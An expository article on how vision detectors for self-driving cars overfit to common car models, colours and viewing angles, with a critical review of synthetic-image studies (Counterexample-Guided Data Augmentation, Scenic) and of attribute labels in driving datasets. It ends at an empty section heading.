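# Overfitting of vision systems to particular car models, colours and other appearances, and how to detect it

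## What it means to overfit to part of the training data

Computer vision systems learn to find objects from images that people have labelled, and those images never show every appearance an object can have. A collection of street photographs from one country may hold thousands of silver saloons, a few bright green ones and no three-wheeled vans. A system trained on it may find the saloons reliably but hardly ever find the vans. A system has overfit to part of its training data when its performance depends on appearances that were common in training and drops on appearances, or combinations of them, that were rare or absent. This differs from textbook overfitting, in which a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new images in general. A model can pass the standard check for textbook overfitting and still miss the vans.

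An attribute is any describable property of an object or scene, such as colour, car model, viewing angle or weather. A subgroup is all the images that share given attribute values, such as white sports cars seen from behind.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the evidence about cars concerns object detectors. A detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" and a confidence score used to rank the predictions. The score need not be a probability, so far fewer than nine in ten of the boxes that score 0.9 may be right. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, does not interpret the score as a probability.

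An evaluator compares the predicted boxes with boxes that people drew, and measures their agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.75. Each real object can match at most one prediction. Unmatched predictions are false positives, and unmatched objects are misses. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Evaluators don't count true negatives because these would consist of all the area where there is no object, as *HAVT-IVD* (2025), a system for spotting idling vehicles, explains.

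Lowering the minimum score for a box to count raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, which the evaluator draws by sorting the predictions by score and recomputing precision and recall after each one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this area over all classes. The widely used convention of COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced box above would count as correct at four of them.

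mAP is the mean of the average precision for each class, and all cars are pooled into the class "car" before that mean is taken. *Zephyron* keeps results for each class separate so that a common class cannot hide failures on a rare one. The same reasoning applies to kinds of car within the class. However, precision does not divide neatly among subgroups, because a false alarm on an empty road has no colour or model. Recall can be calculated for each subgroup, so the miss rate (one minus recall) at the score threshold the system actually uses is often a more direct measure.

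### Why a good test score can hide the problem

Engineers normally collect one pool of images and split it at random into a training set and a test set. If the model does much better on the training set than on the test set, it has overfitted in the textbook sense. But a random split leaves the same biases in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the consequence with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped positions. It had learned to use location instead of shape, which no test set from the original source could have revealed.

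With car appearances the difficulty is partly one of arithmetic. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, define the risk on a subgroup z as the expected loss on images from that subgroup:

R(z) = E[loss | z]

If the loss is 1 for a missed car and 0 for a found one, R(z) is simply the subgroup's miss rate. When the subgroups do not overlap and together cover everything, the total risk is

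R = Σ p(z) R(z),

where p(z) is the share of objects that belong to z. Now suppose a detector misses 4.0% of cars in general and 60% of one subgroup, which makes up 0.5% of cars. The total is 0.995 × 4.0% + 0.005 × 60%, or 3.98% + 0.30% = 4.28%. In a test set of 10,000 cars, the whole disaster amounts to 28 extra misses. Chance in the choice of test images alone moves a miss rate of 4% by about 0.2 percentage points at that size (one standard error, if the cars are independent), so an engineer who watches the total has little reason to look further. In a smaller test set the subgroup may not turn up at all: among 200 cars drawn at random, the chance of seeing none of its members is 37%.

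The weights p(z) also come from the test set, not from the place where the system will work. If the same subgroup made up a fifth of the traffic at some depot, the same detector would have a miss rate of 15.2% there.

A detector's R(z) can be high partly because of risk that even an ideal predictor would incur. For example, a black car on an unlit road may be nearly invisible to the camera, and the risk this causes is not due to overfitting. Metzen and colleagues subtract this unavoidable risk, and reserve the term "systematic error" for subgroups where the remaining risk is high and a person can say what the images have in common.

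### Four ways the training data can fall short

Training data can fail to cover a case in several ways. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines three of them by how often an attribute value *a* occurs with a given label in training and in testing. A fourth is an unseen combination of familiar values.

A value may have zero probability in training but a positive probability in use. *Semantic Part Detection via Matching* (2018) trained detectors to find car parts using only images of sedans. One standard model, Faster R-CNN, scored 43.05 on sedans, 41.16 on SUVs, 32.18 on minivans and 30.04 on hatchbacks. The effect of leaving a body type out of training evidently varies, since the score fell by less than two points on SUVs but by 13 on hatchbacks. We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop comes from the training set, because hatchback parts might be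 harder for any detector to find.

A value may instead be present but rare. In Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird photographs that Yang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the largest group supplies 73.0% of the training images and the smallest 1.2%. The training data therefore contain only a little evidence about the smallest group, and classifying it correctly reduces the total training error only slightly.

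A detector can also overfit to the combinations of attributes in its training data. It may have seen many red cars and many pickups but never a red pickup. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of gap in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using 15,000 rendered images of five car models, with the viewing angle divided into five ranges. They withheld five of the 25 combinations, one for each model and each range of angles, and trained networks to identify both model and angle. As they included more combinations in training while keeping the number of images fixed, accuracy rose substantially on the withheld combinations and fell somewhat on the familiar ones. Selecting models by the ordinary test score could therefore favour networks that do worse on new combinations.

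*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports a similar result from varying the two quantities separately. Training on more varied combinations helped with new ones, but adding images of the same combinations did not. The paper also proves that if a network represents an object as a sum of one component per attribute value, two combinations per value are enough for it to get all the others right. Large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, classified unseen combinations better than chance but far from perfectly, so they seem to have this structure only in part. Both studies test classification on mostly simple or synthetic images, so the effects should differ in size for street detectors, but plausibly have the same direction.

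Finally, an attribute may have predicted the label in the training data. If nearly every large yellow vehicle in the training images was a bus, the model can learn to treat yellow as evidence for "bus" and is then likely to misclassify a yellow van. Yellow need not be rare for this to happen. The model may have seen many large yellow vehicles, but nearly all of them were buses. The correlation between attribute and label can also vary in strength. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a ten-class benchmark of clothing pictures in which an irrelevant cue agrees with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, compared with 10% for a cue assigned at random.

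Real data sets mix these situations, but it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for a misleading cue may do nothing for a kind of car that is missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets and found that the algorithms improved results on some types of shift but not on others.

### Sensitivity is a measurement

Sensitivity is how much a detector's output changes when one attribute changes and the correct answer does not. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the training data. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) generated images of a purple coupe on a foggy street and tested the FCOS detector on them. The detector labelled the car a suitcase in all 16 versions of the scene when the car was rotated to −80 degrees, but correctly labelled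 it a car in all 16 at −70 degrees.

That is a large sensitivity to angle, but the measurement alone does not establish its cause. The model may have overfitted to common appearances because its training data lacked purple coupes at that angle, or the generated car may have looked odd at −80 degrees. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the images did not cause the errors they found, because those errors occurred mostly in a single detector. For instance, one model classified a yellow sports car as a motorcycle every time, while another never did. But both models were trained on COCO, so a gap in the training data cannot be the whole explanation either; the architecture or the training run must have contributed.

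### Why networks behave this way

Most of the terms used to describe this kind of overfitting come from three accounts from 2019 and 2020. The accounts are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about what would help.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that each class is a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and very many rare. In a training set of n images, some subpopulations will contribute exactly one. A model may be unable to predict well on such a subpopulation until it has seen a member, and then the only way to use that member is to memorise its label. Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

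mem(i) = P(correct on image i, trained with i) − P(correct on image i, trained without i)

The model cannot distinguish a single image of a useful, moderately rare type (with a frequency around 1/n, where n is the number of training images) from an outlier, so it must memorise both to avoid losing the useful ones. In one numerical example with 50,000 images and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a typical long-tailed pattern, a model that fails to fit the only image from a subpopulation loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy overall.

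In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation by training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large classification data set. About 32% of the training images had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. They also found 1,298 test images whose correct classification depended strongly on a single training image. For rare cars, this implies that memorising the only lime-green hatchback in the training data is what lets the model recognise the next one, which runs against the usual meaning of "overfitting".

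Recent experiments partly support the idea. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and penalised the network whenever a side classifier could recover that label from the network's internal features. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a much smaller data set, and on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes the network could no longer predict classes that had few training images. Penalising the last layer also pushed some memorisation into earlier layers, so the penalty controls memorisation imprecisely. Still, the results suggest that stronger regularisation, the usual remedy for textbook overfitting, may worsen failures on rare cars.

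Networks can also sometimes combine pieces they have memorised. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained small networks to add the values of three pictured symbols. Networks that processed each picture separately could handle sums that included two symbols they had seen only once each. Networks that processed all three pictures together did significantly worse, as did networks with a strong penalty against memorising.

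Shortcut learning, as Geirhos and colleagues describe it, concerns what a model learns from common images. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training set and on a test set from the same source but fails elsewhere. In one of their well-known examples, a network recognises cows by the grass. Adding photographs of cows on beaches might correct this, but adding more photographs of cows in pastures will not. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) connects shortcuts to a general tendency of networks to fit simple functions, which usually improves their performance on new data but occasionally worsens it.

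Claims that networks rely on a particular shortcut need testing one by one. Geirhos and colleagues made the well-known claim that standard networks rely on surface texture and largely ignore shape, but it has not held up well. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shape. In the same test of local shape, the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The standard network did rely too heavily on one kind of cue, but that cue was local shape rather than texture, and better training removed much of the dependence. Similarly, a car detector with a colour problem may not "use colour" in any simple way.

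The third account does not assume that the data determine the flaw. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary accuracy did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

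They saw a weaker version of this in ten otherwise identical classifiers of skin conditions, whose accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could account for most of the extra variation, and only one skin type showed signs of a real difference between the models (p = 0.03, in a test they call exploratory).

Underspecification makes a single trained detector poor evidence about its training data. If a detector fails on green hatchbacks after one training run but not after the next, the data did not determine the outcome, and the difference is due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another. Picking the best seed may not solve this, because a seed that does well on one test set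 may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks by how often a proof guarantees that tiny pixel changes cannot alter their answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars.

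## Two studies that traced detection errors to car models and colours

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published two studies that go through the whole procedure on a car detector, from finding a failure to retraining. Both studies tested SqueezeDet, a small neural network that detects objects in real time for self-driving cars. They used only artificial images, so the researchers knew which cars stood where in every training and test image, which is almost never true of street photographs. SqueezeDet is old and small by today's standards, so its error rates are a poor guide to current detectors. But the steps for tracing an error to its supposed cause are much the same for any detector, and they can go wrong in much the same places.

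### Generating images that fail

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built a generator that pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. Its library held 36 car models, including economy, family and sports cars seen from the front and from the rear, and 35 backgrounds such as deserts, forests and motorways. Fourteen settings determine an image: the background, up to three car models, a sideways position and a distance for each car, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole picture. For each road, a person marks the area where cars may stand and sets how large a car should look at its near and far edges, and the generator calculates the sizes in between. The generator also records the true bounding box of each car it places, so nobody has to label the images.

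The researchers trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 random images and tested it on 750 more from the same generator. Precision was 98.5% and recall 98.4%, both averaged over images. They then searched the settings for failures, which they defined as images with precision or recall below 75% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Because an image contains at most three cars, one missed car always makes it a failure. One false box does too, unless the image contains three cars and the detector finds them all.

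They searched with random sampling and with three methods that spread the samples out or steer them towards errors. Each of the four methods supplied 1,500 failures, half for retraining and half for testing. On the test half from random sampling, precision was 61.7% and recall was 74.3%. On failures from the method that steers samples towards errors, precision was 37.2% and recall was 48.7%.

These scores are consistent with the 98% because the researchers kept only images on which the detector failed, which guaranteed low scores. The failure rate is more informative. Random sampling produced 103 failures in 10,000 images, or about 1%. That figure is uncertain, though, because a recall of 98.4% on the ordinary test set implies that at least 1.6% of those images contained a missed car and so counted as failures.

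### The error table

For every failure, the program added a row to what Dreossi and colleagues call an error table. Their example table lists three failures: a Toyota in a tunnel, and a BMW and another Toyota on forest roads. Its columns give the car model, the environment, the number of the background picture, the brightness, and the car's sideways position and distance.

Some columns hold settings that the generator controls directly, such as brightness. Others hold a person's descriptions of the pictures in the library, such as a car's colour, the direction it faces or the type of road. The real tables had many more columns than the illustration.

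For properties without a natural order, the researchers counted how often each combination occurred. In one set of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. In a later set, the most frequent car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, which they noted all have uncommon designs. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre, where the many details lead to false positives.

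It is tempting to conclude that the detector had overfitted to ordinary-looking cars, but the counts can't establish this. A count of failures needs a base rate, which is how often the same combination occurred among all the images tested. Thirteen is 2.6% of 500. If the combination also made up 2.6% of the tested images, white cars in forests failed no more often than anything else. The quantity to compare is

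failure rate = failures with the combination / tested images with the combination,

and an error table contains only the numerator.

The omission matters less for single car models under random sampling, which picks each model about equally often, but some models will still appear more often than others by chance. Suppose that 500 failed images contain two cars each on average and that the car model has no effect. Each of the 36 models would appear about 28 times, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the most frequent one would appear nearly 40 times. Dreossi and colleagues give no counts for the Porsche, the Corvette and the Fiat, so a reader can't tell whether these appeared more often than chance would explain.

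Even if they did stand out, the counts can't separate the effect of the light green from that of the Fiat's shape, because each car picture came in its own colour and colour was not one of the fourteen settings. The effect could also come from something else peculiar to that picture, such as how cleanly it was cut out.

These cars weren't rare in the training data either. The same random generator produced the training set, so each of the 36 models should have appeared there about 80 times, assuming the generator chose one, two or three cars equally often. If the Porsche really was harder to detect, rarity can't be the reason. Perhaps few of the other 35 models resembled it, so the network had less relevant evidence to learn from, or perhaps that picture is hard for any detector.

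For numerical properties, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out and gives each property a weight in that direction. They interpreted the weights in two opposite ways. When introducing the method, they took a small weight to mean that the detector is not robust to changes in the property, and a large one to mean that it fails whatever the property's value. In their first experiment, the largest weights were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast, and they concluded that the detector was not robust to these properties. In the later experiment, the weights were 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. They concluded that the detector was more sensitive to alterations of the image than to the cars' positions, again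 treating small weights as a sign of sensitivity.

The original interpretation makes more sense. If the detector fails with cars at every sideways position, the failures will vary widely in position, and position doesn't decide the outcome. However, a property that the sampler varied widely will also vary widely among the failures, so the weights are hard to interpret without the same analysis of all the tested images. Anyone who builds an error table can avoid both difficulties by also logging the successes and calculating a failure rate for each value of each property.

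### Retraining on the failures

Dreossi and colleagues added 750 failures to the 1,500 training images and retrained the network. For comparison, they used standard augmentation, applying random cropping, mirroring and blurring to half of the original images without regard to what the network gets wrong. The table gives the results, averaged over five experiments, on a test set that mixes failures from all four search methods.

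| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 failures from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With 750 failures from random sampling with a minimum difference between images | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| With 750 failures from evenly spread sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 750 failures from sampling steered towards errors | 78.4% | 78.7% |
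| With 250 failures from sampling guided by the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

On average across all five test sets of failures, adding failures from random sampling raised precision by 14.4 percentage points and recall by 14.6, while standard augmentation raised them by 4.9 and 4.5.

Part of each gain probably comes from testing on images that the original network got wrong. Some of those errors would have been accidents of one training run, like the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between networks with different random seeds. A second network trained on the same 1,500 images would have got some of those images right. Dreossi and colleagues did not train one for comparison, but standard augmentation is a rough substitute, so the advantage of about 10 points over standard augmentation is better evidence than the full 14. They also didn't try adding 750 ordinary images, which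 would have shown how much of the gain came from having more data.

When the researchers restricted the generator to the cars, backgrounds and settings singled out in the error table, 329 of 10,000 images failed, compared with 103 under random sampling. This is the closest the study comes to a base-rate check, because it suggests that the properties in the table are associated with failure, at least when taken together. It is not a clean check, because evenly spread sampling produced 287 failures without using the table, although over many samples it should fail about as often as random sampling. The researchers also report elsewhere that evenly spread sampling took 92 seconds per failure and random sampling only 30, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

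Finally, they repeated the cycle, each time searching for failures of the best network so far and adding them to its training set. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision and recall on the ordinary test set rose slightly, both reaching 99.7% in the best network of the third round. But each search still found new failures. On those found after the first retraining, the retrained network scored 59.2% in precision and 84.1% in recall. After the second retraining, the figures were 53.1% and 70.2%.

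The researchers treat the growing search time as an informal measure of confidence in the networks. This is reasonable if each round looked for a similar number of failures, but it covers only failures that this generator can produce, which has 36 car models and 35 roads. The third round may also have undone some earlier repairs. On the failures from the first round, the best second-round network reached a precision of 86.5%, while the four third-round networks scored between 71.1% and 83.8%.

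### One car detected as three

In the second study, the researchers took one image that the detector got wrong and tested which of its features mattered. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language for describing scenes. A user writes down what a scene contains and how it may vary, and the software generates random scenes that fit the description. A line that specifies only a car produces a random model in a random colour, at a random point on a road and facing along it. A few more words can fix any of these properties. A short program can therefore describe either one exact scene or a broad category, so the researchers could describe the failed image and then loosen one constraint at a time.

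They rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its cars are three-dimensional models that can turn and change colour, unlike the flat pictures in the earlier study. Because its map of the game world was imperfect, the software sometimes placed cars on pavements, and the researchers removed those images by hand.

They trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. On 200 new images generated from the same descriptions, precision was 83.1% and recall 92.6%. Precision was 85.7% in sunshine at noon and 72.8% in rain at midnight, while recall hardly differed (94.3% and 92.8%). They suggest that the training set may have contained too few rainy nights, because rain was less likely than sunshine under the default settings. But darkness was not rare, since the time of day is uniform over 24 hours in the extended version of the study, *Scenic* by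 Fremont, Kim and colleagues. Cars are also harder to see on a rainy night, whatever the training data contain.

One image showed a single car from behind, at a slight angle. SqueezeDet drew three boxes, of which one was correct, so precision was 33.3% and recall 100%. The detector found the car but also reported two that didn't exist, which is a different error from missing an unusual car. Precision can be tied to a particular model and colour because the scene contains only one car.

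### Varying the failed scene

Fremont and colleagues wrote nine variations of the scene, each keeping some features fixed and letting others vary. They rendered 150 images of each variation and ran the same network on them without retraining.

| What varied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Position, heading and colour, by small amounts | 62.8% | 100% |
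| Position, with the car still close to the camera | 53.1% | 99.3% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% | 100% |
| Position, with the car still close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |
| Car model, with the car still close | 58.6% | 100% |

In a scene with one car, a precision of 50% means the detector drew one false box as well as the correct one. It almost always found the car, so all the differences of interest are in the number of false boxes.

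The researchers worked through the variations in three rounds. After the first three variations, they judged that model and colour were the most relevant features and the background the least. The next four seemed to confirm that model and colour mattered, since precision rose from 50.5% to 61.3% when these varied along with the background. Angle also seemed to matter, because letting it vary with position raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%. The last two variations tested the effect of closeness. Keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4% at the same apparent angle, and among close cars, varying the model raised it only from 53.1% to 58.6%. The researchers concluded that car model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed.

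The study gives no margins of error. If the standard deviation of precision across images is 30 points, an average over 150 images has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.5. On that assumption, the gap of almost 30 points between varying the car and varying the background is far too large to be chance. The gains of 10.8 points from model and colour and 8.6 from angle are probably real, but the 6.5 points for closeness and the 5.5 for the model of a close car could be noise. Testing the same scenes before and after each change would have given smaller errors for the same number of images.

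The 33.3% is also a misleading baseline. The researchers picked the scene because the detector failed on it, so almost any change was likely to improve the score, and every variation did. Ordinary scenes are a better comparison. With a random model and colour in the same spot, precision came close to the 83.1% of the general test set. With the original car at any position and angle, it was only 67.5%, even though the scenes were set at noon under a clear sky, conditions in which the network otherwise reached 85.7%. The comparison is rough because the general scenes contain up to four cars, but it suggests that something about this car caused errors in many scenes besides the original one.

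The claim that the background mattered least is weaker. When the model and colour varied, the detector scored 80.3% against the original background but only 61.3% when the background varied too. That 19-point drop is larger than the effect of angle or closeness. The background had seemed unimportant because the researchers first varied it with a car that the detector handled badly against most backgrounds. Changing one feature at a time, starting from a failure, can miss such interactions between features.

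Model and colour also changed together in the variation with the best score, so the cause could have been either one or only certain pairings of the two. The last row is the only one that lists a change of model but not of colour, and it applies only to close cars. Small changes of colour came with small changes of position and heading. To separate the effects of model and colour, the researchers would have needed to test the original model in many colours, and many models in the original colour, with the rest of the scene fixed.

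### What the training set contained

If the network had overfitted to common cars, the failing car should have been uncommon in the training set. This can be checked with the published code. An appendix to *Scenic*, in the version by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), contains the program for the failed scene. The car is a Dominator, one of the game's muscle cars, in a pinkish grey (red 187, green 162 and blue 157 on a scale from 0 to 255). It is noon and the sky is clear. According to the coordinates, the car is about 10 metres from the camera and turned by about 7 degrees.

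The released code of Scenic lists 13 car models with equal weights. The 4,000 training images contained 10,000 cars, so each model, including the Dominator, would have appeared about 770 times. Scenic's default colours come from a 2012 survey by the paint manufacturer DuPont. By default, 24% of cars start as white, 19% as black, 16% as silver, 15% as grey, 10% as red, 7% as blue, 5% as brown or beige, 2% as yellow or gold and 2% as green. The software then adds random noise to hue, saturation and lightness.

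The failing car's colour was not unusual either. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, it differs from the standard silver by about 0.5 in lightness, less than that in hue, and about 1.5 in saturation. Silver is the third most common starting colour, so the training set would have contained many cars of roughly this shade, including some Dominators.

The error therefore can't be explained by the network having hardly ever seen this model or this colour. But it may have seen few examples with the same combination of model, shade, distance and angle. The default viewing range is 30 metres, so if cars were spread evenly over the visible area, only about one in nine would be within 10 metres of the camera, though the share would be higher on a narrow road. Few of those would be Dominators in a similar shade and at a similar angle to the one in the error. Another possibility is that this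 small network tends to draw several boxes on a large grey car close to the camera, regardless of which cars it was trained on.

Yellow and green cars were the rare ones in this training set. Each colour made up 2% of the cars, so about 200 of the 10,000 would have been green, including about 15 Dominators. Fremont and colleagues report no scores by colour, so the study doesn't directly test whether the detector did worse on the rare colours.

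### Replacing a tenth of the training images

To repair the network, the researchers replaced 400 of the 1,000 one-car training images, or 10% of the whole set, and trained again. Because the car model seemed to matter little among close cars, they generated cars of any model close to the camera, rather than Dominators specifically. In a separate run, they generated close cars at a shallow angle. As a baseline, they used 400 copies of the single failed image, altered by cropping, mirroring and blurring. They tested each network on 400 general images.

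| Replacement for 10% of the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The altered copies made the network worse. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to slight variants of one picture, which is plausible because those variants made up a tenth of the training data. Similar alterations helped in the earlier study, but they were applied to half of a varied training set. Similarly, the shallow-angle images may have helped less than the other images of close cars because they covered only a narrow range of angles.

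Close cars raised precision by 4.5 points, but recall fell by 1.1. Precision and recall would also change in these directions if the network simply gave its doubtful boxes lower scores. Average precision, which covers all score thresholds, would help to distinguish this from better detection, but the researchers don't report it for this experiment, or the spread between training runs. In another of their experiments, described below, precision on an ordinary test set had a spread of 2.3 to 3.7 points between runs. That experiment used different data and half as many training steps, but it suggests that a gain of 4.5 points could partly be luck.

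Even if the gain is real, it was measured on general images. It shows that more close cars made a better training set, but it isn't direct evidence of why the detector detected three cars in place of one Dominator. The researchers don't report how the retrained network did on the original image or the nine variations. To test whether the car's model or colour caused the error, they would have had to vary the number of cars of that model or colour in the training set and compare the result with a control that replaced the same 400 images with new ordinary ones.

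### Stronger evidence from overlapping cars

A related experiment supports the method of repair better, although it concerns cars that partly hide each other rather than the appearance of cars. It used targeted replacement, which swaps part of a training set for images of a weak subgroup without changing the set's size. Fremont and colleagues started with 5,000 images from the public data set "Driving in the Matrix", which other researchers had collected by taking screenshots while the game's own software drove around. They replaced 250 of these images, or 5%, with images in which one car partly hides another. They repeated the training eight times with different random selections of images.

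Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, with spreads of 6.1 and 3.2 points between runs. Recall rose from 65.7% to 67.3%, which is within the variation between runs. On the original kind of image, precision (72.9% to 73.1%) and recall (37.1% to 37.0%) barely changed. Average precision, which the researchers also calculated here, rose from 61.7% to 65.8% on overlapping cars, with spreads of 2.2 and 1.2 points, and stayed at about 36% on the original images. If these spreads are standard deviations, the gain in average precision is more than four times its standard error, while the gain in precision at a single threshold is about two and a half times its standard error. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from chance variation in training or from a shift in the balance between missed cars and false detections.

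They also varied how many images they replaced. They started with 1,000 images of two cars at random positions, replaced up to 30% of them with images of overlapping cars, and again averaged eight runs for each mixture.

| Share of overlapping images in training | Recall on overlapping cars | Precision on overlapping cars | Recall on ordinary two-car images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.1% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
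| 10% | 86.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| 30% | 90.1% | 96.0% | 96.5% |

Recall on overlapping cars rose by 4.8 points with the first tenth, by 2.8 with the second and by only 0.4 with the third, and results varied by less than 2 points between runs. For each run the researchers took the best scores from five moments late in training, so all the figures are slightly too high, but this applies to every mixture. Recall rose with the first two tenths and then levelled off, with no loss on ordinary images, which is much stronger evidence that the composition of the training data mattered than a single retraining could provide. The researchers ran no comparable series in which they changed the share of one car model or one colour.

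## Auditing a detector on real images and real vehicles

Engineers usually have a detector and a set of street photographs in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle, rather than a generator that records the model and colour of every car. The easiest way to look for failures is to add attribute labels to those boxes and compare miss rates. The auditor fixes the score and IoU thresholds, runs the detector on every image, marks each true box as found or missed, and calculates the miss rate for each colour, body type or other attribute.

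The auditor has to label the boxes that people drew rather than the detector's own, because a car the detector missed has no detector box to label and would be left out of the count. Annotators miss cars too. If an annotator overlooked a black car on an unlit road, the audit can't count it as a miss by the detector.

It also helps to record conditions that might explain a difference between subgroups, such as the time of day, the weather, the camera, the size of the bounding box and how much of the car is hidden. Without these records, an auditor who finds that the detector does worse on black cars can't check whether their colour is the reason.

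### Which cars the driving data sets contain

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 50,000 vehicles in three public datasets: KITTI (around Karlsruhe, Germany), BDD100K (several US cities) and nuImages (Boston and Singapore). Annotators recorded each vehicle's type (car, truck, bus, van, motorcycle or other), its colour and, for cars, a size or body style. "Small" means the smallest market segment, "medium" the next two, and "large" everything above, including all SUVs and estate cars.

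| Share of labelled vehicles | KITTI | BDD100K | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or white | 74.1% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Red | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Yellow | 2.8% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Green | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Colour unknown | 10.1% | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| Large car | 44.8% | 65.4% | 45.8% |
| Medium car | 23.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Small car | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Convertible | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
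| Pickup | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Vehicle colours are similar across the datasets, but body types differ. About one vehicle in 12 is a small car in KITTI, compared with one in 150 in BDD100K, and pickups are almost absent from KITTI. A detector trained on one of these datasets could plausibly do worse on the streets of the other. Fernández Llorca and colleagues ran no detectors on the labelled vehicles and left that comparison to later work.

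Having few examples of some vehicles also limits what an audit can find. The target for BDD100K was 30,000 vehicles, which would include about 200 small cars and 420 green vehicles. If colour and size are unrelated, only about three would be small green cars, far too few to estimate a miss rate. In nuImages, the annotation tool copied a vehicle's labels to the other frames in the same sequence, so there are fewer different cars than boxes.

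The researchers labelled only boxes of at least 8,000 pixels (about 90 by 90), because people can't judge the colour or type of a much smaller car. That threshold excludes about three quarters of the annotated vehicles in the three collections. Most of the excluded vehicles are distant, and detectors tend to miss distant cars. An audit with these labels would therefore provide little evidence about whether an unusual colour makes a distant car harder to detect.

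### When the label is wrong or missing

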